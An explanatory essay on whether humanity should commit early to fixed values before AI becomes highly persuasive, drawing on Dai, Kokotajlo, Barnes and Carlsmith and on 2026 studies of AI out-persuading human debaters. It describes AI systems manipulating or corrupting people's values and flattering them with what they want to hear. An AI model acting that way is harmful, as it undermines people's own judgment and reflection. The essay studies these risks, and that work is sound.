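# The argument for fixing human values before AI becomes highly persuasive

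## What does the argument say, and where do its parts come from?

The argument for fixing human values before AI becomes highly persuasive comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. It starts from the worry that AI systems that are very good at changing minds might change what people think is good or right. People changed in this way are poorly placed to judge whether the change was for the better. If enough else is true, one conclusion is that humanity should settle its values soon, while it can still judge them for itself.

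An imaginary assembly has to decide which values powerful AI systems will serve, and its decision will bind everyone for a very long time. Its members can vote this year, or they can vote in ten years and in the meantime take moral advice from AI systems that get better at giving it every year. Waiting would give them ten more years to think about matters on which they may well be wrong today, such as what people owe to animals or to distant generations. But the people who vote in ten years may hold their views because an AI adviser knew which words would move them, and they might feel exactly as sure of themselves as people who had thought the matter through.

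In this debate, a person's values are the general standards by which she judges what is good or right. A member of the assembly who stops thinking that the suffering of strangers matters has changed a value, while one who changes her mind about a tax has only changed an opinion. Values can change for the better, and most people can name a view that they or their grandparents were right to give up. Reflection is the revision of one's values through reasoning, experience and discussion, in ways one accepts as sound. Value drift is a change in values over time that nobody chose through reflection. Compromised judgment is moral judgment changed by an influence that the person would have rejected beforehand if she had understood it. The size of the change doesn't matter. An honest argument can change a member's whole outlook without compromising her judgment, while flattery she would have rejected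 compromises it even if her views shift only slightly.

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values holds power and can no longer be displaced. Early commitment means deciding now, in a way that is hard to undo, which values will guide powerful AI or lasting institutions. A completely successful early commitment would itself be a lock-in, so people who make the argument are recommending one lock-in because they fear a worse one.

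### The seven premises

1. Present human judgment about values is sound enough to act on.
2. AI will become able to change the values of a large share of people.
3. This will happen before humanity would otherwise have settled its values.
4. The people affected will not notice.
5. Nobody will undo the change afterwards.
6. No weaker protection is enough.
7. A commitment made now would hold, and would be better than a later one made with compromised judgment.

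Therefore humanity should make an early commitment.

If AI never becomes able to change values on a large scale (2), the members would simply get ten years of good and bad advice, and the assembly should wait. It should also wait if AI gains that ability only after the members have done their thinking and voted (3). Persuasive AI might still be dangerous in that case, but it would not be a reason to hurry the vote.

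Whether people would notice (4) matters because people who notice can act later. If members could tell when an adviser had manipulated them, they wouldn't need to commit now. They could postpone the vote, record their current beliefs, and dismiss the advisers at the first sign of trouble. The case for commitment would also be weaker if the change would wear off or someone would reverse it (5), because the harm would be limited to some bad years. But members who recovered their judgment in year fifteen would still be bound by a vote they cast in year ten, so the premise has to cover what people do while their judgment is compromised as well as their state of mind. The change could also last even if people noticed it. A member might learn exactly how an adviser changed her and still refuse to go back, because by her new standards she has improved.

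The argument depends heavily on the claim that nothing weaker would do (6). The assembly could keep AI advisers out of the building for ten years, admit only those that passed some test of honesty, or wait two years and look again. If any of these worked well enough, it would be better than voting now, because the members would keep their chance to learn something.

A person can accept everything about the danger and still reject early commitment, because she thinks that present judgment is poor (1) or that a commitment would not do its job (7). These two doubts are easy to confuse. A mediocre choice made this year could be better than a corrupted one made in ten years and still bind people for centuries, so present judgment has to be good enough that fixing its results is tolerable in itself. If both votes would turn out badly, the members have a reason to look for another option. People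 who could not notice a future change may also have missed a past one, which is a further reason to doubt present judgment. The commitment also has to hold. If the members vote this year and their successors decide what the vote meant after ten years of AI advice, that advice can still affect the outcome.

### Where the premises come from

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form. The seven premises are a reconstruction, drawn mainly from three writers on AI safety: Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher; Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress; and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems. Each has described part of the danger, but none concludes that humanity should fix its values now.

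Dai contributed most to the idea that AI could change values widely (2). In 2018 he described two problems he thought other researchers were neglecting. He returned to them in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), where he argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right.

One problem is that an AI could corrupt human values by accident, even if it is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its user wants. Dai compared human values to an image classifier that handles ordinary photographs well. Such a classifier can give absurd answers when someone alters a picture very slightly (an adversarial example), and it can fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on (a distributional shift). Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. They probably make sense only within a limited range of situations, and outside it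 they may give close to random answers.

The accident could happen in several ways. AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. It might offer pleasures that some part of a person's motivation cannot resist, as games and social media already do in a weaker form. An AI that tries to find out what its user would like most is in effect searching for whatever her values respond to most strongly, and such a search is also a good way to find cases where those values go wrong. If she asks for moral arguments, the AI may produce ones that are wrong but extremely convincing, with no intent to deceive.

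The other problem Dai raises is deliberate manipulation. If many AI systems have different owners, each owner has a reason to use his systems to shift other people's values in a direction that suits him. Dai thought attackers would have the easier job, because they can measure success by whether the target accepts the value or starts to act on it. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear how a machine could learn to do this. People could refuse all outside contact, but their moral development would suffer.

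The premise that people will not notice (4) comes from the same place. The attack that Dai had in mind looks like a normal conversation about ethics, and its false step is a philosophical one that neither the target nor her AI can identify. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with him about whether an equally capable AI could spot it.)

Dai also made a remark that comes close to a reason for early commitment. People who think their values are finished can tell their AIs to block every message that might change them, but people who think they still have moral questions to answer can't do this without giving up on the answers. So people with settled values have an advantage in a contest of manipulation. Dai treated this as bad news, since the people who feel no need for further moral development may well be the ones with mistaken values. An advocate of early commitment could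 instead argue that people should settle their values because settled values are easier to defend.

The timing (3) depends on how soon AI can change values and how long humanity would need to settle them by itself. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues that powerful persuasion tools may arrive early. Its examples range from software that analyses an audience, through news feeds, chatbots and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next, to drugs that make people more suggestible. Most of these already exist in a weak form, and improving them does not take artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. A chatbot that is too dull to hold people's interest might still be a good coach. Past propagandists also learned slowly from noisy evidence, but software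 that talks to millions of people can quickly measure which approach works on whom.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, gave a related reason. An attempt at persuasion can take only minutes or hours and feedback on it is plentiful, so developers may be able to train systems for it well before they can train them to carry out plans over months or years. Companies can also create persuasive systems unintentionally, because training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

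Both essays date from the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and both are cautious. Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve slowly and defences against them to improve too, with a real but not massive net decline in how well societies reason together. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment as usually understood. Barnes, who credits many of her ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, noted that human evolution should have weeded out easy ways to manipulate people. She also had the impression that most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been wrong. She estimated that the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard alignment failures.

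Dai thought it fairly likely that humanity would need at least a hundred years to answer the philosophical questions. If he is right, the timing premise is nearly safe, because persuasive AI would only have to arrive within a century. But the same estimate weakens the premise that present judgment is sound enough to act on (1), since a civilisation that needs another hundred years to answer the questions may not be fit to lock in its answers now. An advocate has to hold that present values are good enough to fix even though most of the thinking remains. In later discussions, Dai has instead favoured a pause in AI development, for decades if need be, to give reflection more time.

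Kokotajlo and Barnes both explain why changed values might last (5), and neither account depends on an all-powerful manipulator. Kokotajlo treats ideologies as competitors. Good persuasion tools help an ideology keep its followers and recruit more, and large ideologies have more money and data for building such tools. He therefore expected fewer, stronger ideologies, with fewer schisms. In the discussion that followed, he granted that he may have overemphasized the number, and that there could be as many ideologies as now, with each better at keeping its followers. He also imagined people using the tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs.

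Barnes argued that people generally want to keep their ideology and pass it on, but at present followers lapse and children adopt only some of their parents' beliefs. Persuasive AI could remove many of these obstacles, and the ideologies that spread most aggressively would gain most. Once that was under way, fear of being manipulated by someone else's AI would give people a further reason to limit themselves and their children to material they agree with. At the extreme, Barnes saw either isolated camps that can no longer cooperate or stable authoritarian rule. In both cases, people lose the ability to reflect on moral questions together. In her pessimistic scenario for ten years on, people are enthusiastic about technology that locks in beliefs and see it as protection from misinformation.

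She found some early signs of the motive. In 2016 about a quarter of people in Britain would have been unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing party, a share that had grown since 2008, and in the United States about 40 per cent would have been upset. Personalised AI tutors could give such parents far more control than the choice of a school does. (Figures about marriage are weak evidence about how people would treat AI, and Barnes offers them only as a trend.)

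Barnes's account supports the premise about permanence but weakens the conclusion. She describes families, parties and churches each committing early to their own values. A sect that feared outside AI could replace "humanity" with its own name in the seven premises and reach the same conclusion. An advocate of the argument can answer that an assembly's open commitment on behalf of everyone is different from thousands of private ones, but must then explain how the assembly would commit before the sects do and why they would accept its vote.

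Dai wanted AI designs that refer back to idealised versions of their users. He thought a powerful enough AI of this kind might undo the corruption of human values after the fact. But he wrote that corruption that happens before developers switch to such a design "probably won't get rolled back".

The claim that no weaker protection is enough (6) has the least support in this literature, since the same writers spend much of their effort on weaker protections. Dai listed five ways in which AI might turn out well in spite of the philosophical difficulty:

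- People solve the important problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
- They work out how philosophical reasoning itself functions, a subject he calls metaphilosophy, and program that.
- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people.
- Humanity stops technological progress for a "long reflection" of thousands or millions of years.
- AI stays corrigible, meaning open to correction by its users, and keeps them safe until they have found the answers.

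He thought it hard to follow any of these without something going wrong. Early commitment resembles the plan of solving everything in advance, except that people only have to commit to their answers, not get them right.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about corrigible AI in his exchange with Dai. Deliberate corruption seemed to him to be an incentive problem that policy might handle. He expected overseers who care about philosophy to think of the risk of accidental value drift, and said a corrigible AI could avoid asking them questions that might corrupt them until they had a theory of which questions do so. Dai replied that competition would push AI companies to serve end users, many of them less careful, and that an AI may need to ask its users about many things in a fast-moving world.

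Barnes proposed more everyday measures: avoid building systems that are too good at persuasion, limit the time people spend with AI, ban or label systems that manipulate, build filters, and give people a way to check that they are talking to a human. Christiano would put off moral deliberation until the period of fast technological change is over. Under his proposal, the assembly would neither vote this year nor take AI advice. Nobody has shown that any of these measures would be enough, but an advocate of early commitment has to explain why each would fail.

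The three writers lean against the conclusion that human values should be fixed before AI becomes highly persuasive. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019), a list that Dai drew up and Kokotajlo later offered to maintain, includes "premature value lock-in", meaning freezing one's current idea of the good into the formal goal that an AI maximises. The list has also included entries for the accidental and the deliberate corruption of human values, so Dai counts corruption and premature fixing as separate risks. However, a 2020 entry on commitment races, in which parties rush to bind themselves before their rivals do, acknowledges that hesitating to commit can also be unwise.

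Dai intended the list to stress that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that there are many separate routes to disaster. The case for early commitment, by contrast, needs all seven of its premises to be true. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 21 per cent. The premises are not really independent, since a change that nobody notices is also more likely to last, so this figure is only a rough guide to how moderate doubts combine.

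In an exchange with Christiano, Dai came close to describing this argument. He imagined people who respond to a volatile and unpredictable world by locking in what they currently think their values are, or by asking their AI systems to protect them from value drift. He gave this as an example of failure, because such people cannot tell drift from philosophical progress and so prevent both. Barnes wanted developers to align models to truthfulness rather than to specific sets of values, and warned that even careful work on truthfulness could lock in existing biases. Kokotajlo asked for more research, and for AI policy plans that consider that public reasoning may be worse by the time critical decisions are made.

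The nearest thing to an endorsement comes from people who define a person's deepest values as those the person does not want to change. They see most apparent moral growth as people learning more about the world and so serving the same ends better, and they see a change in the ends themselves as a loss to whoever held them. Writers on value learning, in which an AI infers what people want and acts on it, have therefore considered fixing the standard at human values as they stood just before superintelligent AI arrived. The objection is that people of the 2020s have hardly had to think about uploaded minds or large-scale genetic engineering, so their views on such things are naive. Whether naive values can also be mistaken depends partly on whether there is any moral truth.

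## Does the argument depend on there being no moral truth?

Someone who believes in moral truth can also argue for early commitment, because she can fear that AI will lead people away from it. But the argument is stronger if there is no moral truth and people judge the future only by the values they have today. Many people who deny moral truth don't judge the future that way.

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone values. For a realist, if animal suffering matters, it would still matter even if every member of the assembly stopped caring about it. Moral anti-realism denies this, and in this debate it usually means that moral standards depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. An anti-realist who goes by the values people have now would give an assembly quite different advice about whether to vote this year from one who goes by the values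 people would have after reflection.

### If there is a moral truth

To a moral realist, compromised judgment makes people worse at finding the moral truth. An AI adviser that picks its words for their effect can persuade the members whether or not its conclusions are true. After ten years, their beliefs about animals or distant generations may have little connection with the moral facts, and they won't find the error by checking those beliefs with the same compromised judgment.

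But people's moral judgment may already be faulty. Earlier generations were confident in moral views that almost everyone now rejects, so a moral realist should expect some of her own views to be wrong. If the assembly votes this year, it will make its current errors permanent. Realism is therefore mainly a reason to protect inquiry, and it supports fixing values early only if nobody can protect it. A realist would much prefer ten years of honest thought to either a mediocre vote now or a corrupted one later, though she may still prefer the mediocre vote to the corrupted one.

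In *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an older version of this worry, from C. S. Lewis. Lewis, a realist, imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide the values of everyone who comes after it. He called the few people who would use this power the "conditioners", and feared that they would no longer believe in moral truth and would treat their descendants as a poultry-keeper treats his birds. Carlsmith rejects much of Lewis's reasoning, but he agrees that if there is a moral truth, it would be terrible to lose sight of it through a mistaken anti-realism. He also points out that even if one generation decides democratically, it is very small compared with the number of people the decision affects. The members of an assembly that votes early would be conditioners in this sense, so a realist who shares Lewis's fear has to worry about the vote as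 well as the AI advisers.

### If present values are the only standard

Suppose there is no moral truth, and the members judge everything by the values they have this year. One member cares about the suffering of strangers and learns that in ten years she will have stopped caring. Her later self will want different things, but she won't be mistaken, because there is no moral truth to be mistaken about. But the member is voting now, and by her present values a future with less concern for strangers is worse.

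The case for early commitment is strongest if there is no moral truth, because waiting then can't improve anyone's values, whereas it might if there were one. People could still learn useful facts, such as which animals feel pain, but they could fix their goals now and leave open how to achieve them.

The present-values view has an awkward consequence for people who worry specifically about AI. Suppose the member loses her concern for strangers, either because an AI adviser flatters her out of it or because an honest friend argues her out of it over a year. Only the flattery compromises her judgment, but if she cares only about the outcome, the difference between compromised judgment and reflection doesn't matter, because she loses the same thing she values either way. To be consistent, she should also be wary of good books and long friendships, since persuasive AI enlarges a danger they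 already pose.

People judging by their present values also won't necessarily rank changed values lower, since most people have wishes about their own values. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) gives several examples. Harriet has a sadistic desire to see a co-worker fail, and wishes she didn't have it. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised that she mainly wants to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would rather give the money to fight malaria if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Harriet's present values would give her good reason to refuse a device that kept her desires exactly as they are.

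Many anti-realists reject present values as the standard because, although they deny that there is a moral truth, they want to be able to question their values and outgrow some of them. Someone who goes by her present values alone can discover that she was wrong about a fact, but she will find it much harder to make sense of the thought that she might now be wrong about what to care about.

People's present values are also less definite than the view requires. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into one slot in its design. Anyone can read Clippy's values in that slot, and an engineer could make Clippy cleverer while checking that the slot stays the same. People have no such slot. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy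 the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last. But he still holds all three, so an assembly that wanted to fix his present values would find that they contradict each other.

### If the standard is what people would value after reflection

The usual anti-realist alternative is that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process that improves her thinking. The process might give her more information or time, or reduce her biases. The word "because" makes this view anti-realist. A realist can agree that a perfectly informed person would value the right things, but would say that this person has discovered the truth. On the anti-realist view, those things are right for her because she would value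 them.

On this view, manipulation is bad because it leads people away from what they would value after reflection. But present values are only a starting point, so fixing them could also keep people from reaching those values. To choose between waiting and voting, the members need to know which changes count as reflection.

Carlsmith, whose best guess about ethics had been something like this, doubts that there is a single answer. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She may see the book as brainwashing before she reads it, but she would see it as a revelation afterwards. With a patient AI adviser in place of the novel, the case is close to the conversation about ethics that worried Wei Dai, except that there may be no mistake for anyone to find.

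Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right process. One is to look for a process that is best on neutral grounds, and full information is the most promising candidate. It would correct factual mistakes, but it wouldn't tell Giovanni how to weigh consistency against his intuitions. People might also reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn things. And a mind that held all the information would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines computing something that the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. The ordinary Carlsmith could make a world of happy puppies instead. The other version tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, and he has no obvious way to decide whether to believe it.

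People could instead let their present attitudes choose the process of reflection. However, they may be divided about how to reflect, and their answers might depend on what they had read recently. This approach also puts those attitudes beyond criticism. Carlsmith notes that some people would choose a process that locks in their beliefs very early and leaves them permanently ignorant. An assembly that votes this year to fix human values might do the same.

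The remaining option is to ask which process people would choose if they had already reflected well. This is circular, because we need a standard of good reflection to say who has reflected well. Looking for a process that people approve of after going through it does not help either, because someone manipulated into loving paperclips may well approve of the manipulation afterward.

If Carlsmith is right, the assembly can't avoid the problem by committing to a process of reflection instead of a list of values, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The members would have to choose the process now, and their choice could partly decide the result.

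Many different processes may still agree on some points, so it doesn't follow that any value is as good as any other. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would end up in favour of torturing cats. He concludes that people can't wait forever to find out what an ideal self would value, and must partly create their values by choosing. If he is right, no future verdict has the authority to make the assembly wait for it, which may be a reason to choose now. But it isn't a reason to prevent anyone from choosing again, because people who come later would also need to create their values by choosing, and a lock-in would stop them.

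A reader of the essay suggested that how much people should risk on reflection depends on how firm their convictions are. People who are very unsure have a lot to gain from reflection and little to lose. People with strong convictions could lose something worth fighting for if they defer to a process nobody understands well, so they might prefer a conservative process that fills the gaps in their views and leaves the firm parts alone. Carlsmith found this plausible, though he thought unsure people might have reason to be conservative too. The assembly could follow this advice by fixing a ban on torture and leaving its view of distant generations open. That would be a much smaller commitment than settling humanity's values, though Dai's warning about people who feel sure of their values would still apply.

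### How can an anti-realist call a change bad?

Lewis thought that without moral truth there is no real difference between teaching people values and conditioning them. His example is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he takes to be the truth, but if he merely finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is using him. Carlsmith accepts that this is a difficulty for anti-realists. They can safely help someone see what follows from her existing values, but if they want her to hold different basic values, they can seem to be just altering her to suit themselves. They can't always avoid this problem, because young children don't have settled values to respect, and adults are partly unformed too.

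One response is to judge a change in values by how it came about. Some writers on AI alignment call such a change legitimate to the degree that the person determined it herself. Someone who takes up classical music because she hopes to come to love it has directed the change, while someone whose news feed has gradually made her easier to predict has not. Carlsmith also asks whether she agreed to the influence, understood what she was getting into, and was free to leave. The method matters to him too, and he is happy for people to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

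An anti-realist can apply all of these standards without mentioning moral truth. Realists need them too, because even if someone knew the true values, it wouldn't be acceptable to force those values into other people's brains. So the idea of compromised judgment doesn't depend on whether moral truth exists.

The standards are harder to apply to an AI adviser, since it would use arguments and thought experiments, which seem the most respectful way to influence people. Under a further test Carlsmith discusses, which came out of conversation with Carl Shulman, an influence is suspect if it would have worked just as well for any other conclusion. An AI that could talk the members into either side of a question would fail. But people's love of their home towns also fails the test, because they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. The test can also miss harmful ideas, since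 some might take hold because of their content.

If self-determination is what makes a change legitimate, committing early can itself be wrong. The alignment writers who use this standard worry that AI could prevent legitimate changes as well as cause illegitimate ones. They argue that a society that stops people from developing their values reduces their freedom to shape their own lives, even if it never manipulates anyone. They also cite John Stuart Mill's observation that people have often been wrong about what is valuable. People should therefore act on their best current view while protecting their ability to change it. An assembly that fixed everyone's values might keep manipulators out, but it would also remove that protection.

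The form of the commitment also matters, because somebody has to write the values down before the members can fix them, and people tend to lose sight of whatever a written standard leaves out. For example, schools that measure learning by grades can end up neglecting curiosity and wisdom. An AI system that pursued the written values very effectively might make the omissions even harder to notice.

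### Do values deserve endorsement because they win?

An anti-realist might not worry about this. Values have always competed, and perhaps whichever values win are good enough, since there is no independent standard for them to fail. This idea was raised in the discussion under Daniel Kokotajlo's persuasion essay, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website.

One commenter there didn't see the problem as specific to AI. Some values spread more easily than others, partly depending on the technology of the time. The commenter expected the values that prevail to stay fairly close to what people already value, so a value like making paperclips would have little chance. The usual hope is that people will be happy with the values that prevail, because deliberation favours more intelligent versions of current values. But if a different technology would have made different values prevail, it's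 hard to see why people should accept whatever their own path happens to favour. They would have preferences about which technological path to take.

Kokotajlo agreed, and also doubted that values adapt quickly enough to keep up with accelerating technology. Even if technology stood still, he saw no clear reason to expect attractive values to be good. He guessed that the opposite view might rest on anti-realism. The argument would be that if present values are the only standard, then they are good, and they are the ones that won under present conditions. He wanted someone to spell that argument out and defend its premises.

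The values that have won so far are good by the standard of the people who hold them, but that doesn't justify trusting whatever values win. People living after ten years of AI persuasion could use the same reasoning to approve of whatever had won by then. A defender of present values would do better to reply that she endorses her values because they are hers, regardless of whether they won. People like Betty, though, give up a value just from learning where it came from.

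The commenter also suggested a limit on how much people should care about value drift. If an ideal future is worth 1, the extinction of all intelligent life originating on Earth is worth 0, and a future with drifted values is worth *v*, then preventing drift gains 1 − *v*, and preventing extinction in a world that will drift anyway gains *v*. Treating these as equally important means setting *v* at 0.5, while treating preventing drift as ten times as important means setting it at 1/11, or about 0.09. The commenter found a ratio of ten very hard to justify, given how unsure people should be about morality, but thought work against drift might still be worthwhile because it could achieve more.

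These numbers matter to the assembly because the future it commits to has to be worth more than the futures that waiting might bring. A member who judges strictly by her present values may set *v* close to zero and accept even a clumsy commitment. If she expects people with changed values to still care about friendship and knowledge, she will set *v* higher, and a commitment that leaves out much of what she cares about could be worse than letting values drift.

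### Does it follow that people may fix their present values?

Anti-realism, the view that there is no moral truth, doesn't by itself favour either vote. If it is right, no set of values is correct or false independently of the people who hold it. Nobody could then object to early commitment on the grounds that the assembly might fix values that are false in that sense, or object to waiting on the grounds that people's values after ten years of AI advice would be.

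To get from the denial of moral truth to early commitment, an advocate needs two more claims. The first is that present values are the right standard for judging all later ones. The second is that present values don't include a strong wish to remain open to change, or that other concerns outweigh that wish. Both are claims about what people care about. The wish to remain open is common enough that an advocate can't just assume it is absent or outweighed.

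It also matters whose values the assembly would fix. If standards depend on attitudes, one member's values may give her a reason to bind everyone else without giving them a reason to agree. Carlsmith argues against Lewis that shaping future values doesn't have to be tyranny. Someone who can bring only one person into existence may choose a lover of joy over a lover of paperclips, which is very different from breaking into the paperclip lover's house and rewiring her brain. But an assembly that votes for all of humanity also binds people who already exist and disagree. Carlsmith thinks humanity should become far wiser before it makes irrevocable choices about its long-term future, and he doesn't think very capable AI would make humanity ready to choose in a hurry.

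Few anti-realists should be certain of their view. Carlsmith leans towards anti-realism but takes seriously the possibility that he is wrong. He thinks the strongest objection to moral realism is that it's unclear how anyone could know the moral facts. But similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness, and people don't usually conclude that there are no truths about those. He therefore wants humanity to be able to notice a moral truth if there is one. An anti-realist who gives realism a one in ten chance has to count the loss of that ability as a drawback of voting early. How serious the drawback is depends on whether people who waited could still find the truth while taking advice from persuasive AI.

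## How persuasive is AI now, compared with people?

In short text conversations about politics, AI now changes people's opinions more than human experts do. For the timing premise to hold, AI would have to change people's values before humanity would otherwise have settled them, which is harder than changing political opinions in a short conversation.

"Persuasive" can mean several things here. An AI could match an ordinary person at changing a stranger's mind, or beat people who are unusually good at persuasion or do it for a living. It could also change the settled values of most of the population, or the minds of the people who would make the commitment, such as the members of the assembly. The case for early commitment depends on AI doing either of the last two. An AI that beats a champion debater at defending a tax might do neither.

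AI could win over decision-makers before it can change most people's values. An assembly is small, so AI advisers could get to know each member and talk to her for years. They also wouldn't have to persuade every member, since eleven changed votes would reverse a 110 to 90 result. But members know that their votes matter, and they can take precautions that a whole population won't.

### AI against human persuaders

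The best comparison comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In total, 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion in 18,978 conversations.

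In the first experiment, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat that typically took 14 minutes. In the chat, an AI or a person tried to persuade them of that position, and the researchers didn't tell them which it was. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, instructed to rely on information.

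The human persuaders had several advantages. One group was the 87 best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues for everyone and did about eight hours of paid research. The top debater won £1,000. A later experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each.

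| Human persuaders | Change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within one experiment, while the other leads pool several, so the two columns don't add up to exactly the same figure for AI in every row.)

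For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI was on average.

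In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for it for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The sum at stake was small, but the result matters because changing people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 versions of an AI conversation and found no correlation between how far a version moved attitudes and how far it moved behaviour. Packing a conversation with information made it better at changing attitudes but not behaviour. In the donation experiment, the AI had instructions to give information specifically about what each gift would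 achieve.

AI is now more persuasive than ordinary people and has beaten several kinds of expert, at least in text. The participants were members of the public paid to take online surveys, so these results don't show whether AI can persuade the people who would decide on a commitment. Knowing the subject protected participants only slightly. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among people who knew little. An assembly would also have to consider who supplies its advisers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a dispute have equally good AI, influence may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

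### Why the AI won

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. So the researchers made an AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to roughly the debaters' length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

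The AI's advantage over champion debaters, then, probably came from fitting more material into the same conversation rather than from choosing its words better. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

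This explanation has some gaps. The limits changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation between group averages. Participants also felt less understood by the slowed AI and enjoyed talking to it less, though these ratings fell only about half as much as their ratings of its arguments.

It's also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing, or people might treat the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. Whether a member's judgment was compromised depends on which explanation is right. If she was convinced by one argument she found good, she has arguably just reflected with the help of a knowledgeable adviser. But if the number of claims swayed her, she would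 probably have rejected that influence had she realized what was persuading her.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning by deceiving them. The distinction is hard to apply when someone is given 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, because hardly anyone could inspect them all in that time, even though each can be inspected on its own.

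If volume of facts is the AI's main strength, its lead may be smaller when the subject is values. Facts about what a policy does can change someone's mind about the policy because she already cares about the effects. They don't so easily change what she cares about. An AI might beat everyone at arguing about a tax and do no better than a good debater at arguing that the suffering of strangers doesn't matter. (There is some evidence that chatbots can move moral judgements too, including *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), with 53 participants.)

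The speed result also suggests a simple safeguard. The assembly could limit its AI advisers to fifty words every minute and a half, which would make them roughly as persuasive as a coached debater. Such a debater still moves people by nearly ten points, so the members wouldn't be safe, but they would face a kind of influence that parliaments have always faced. An advocate of early commitment would have to explain why the limit would fail. One plausible reason is that members would consult a faster AI at home.

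### What a single conversation leaves out

These were conversations between strangers, mostly one per issue, and participants had agreed to have them. Outside a paid study, few people spend 14 minutes letting someone argue with them about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy re-rated their positions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but it fairly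 clearly implies that one conversation with an AI would have only a small lasting effect on the assembly, though it could matter in a close vote.

Speech might be different from text, since an AI can't talk much faster than a person and still be understood. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud about feminism with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for up to 12 minutes. Before and after the conversation, participants rated whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). The researchers gave the model a position to defend but never told it to persuade anyone. It moved people 0.96 points toward its position when it defended the view that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.38 points when it defended the opposite view.

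A third version had no position to defend, and it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Wei Dai's worry about accidental corruption covers cases like this. The effect of one such conversation is small, but a popular model could push all its users in the same direction. The effect may be partly due to the topic, because good arguments for "too far" may be harder to find. The experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't settle whether an AI would be more persuasive than a person in speech.

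### Barnes's forecasts and longer use

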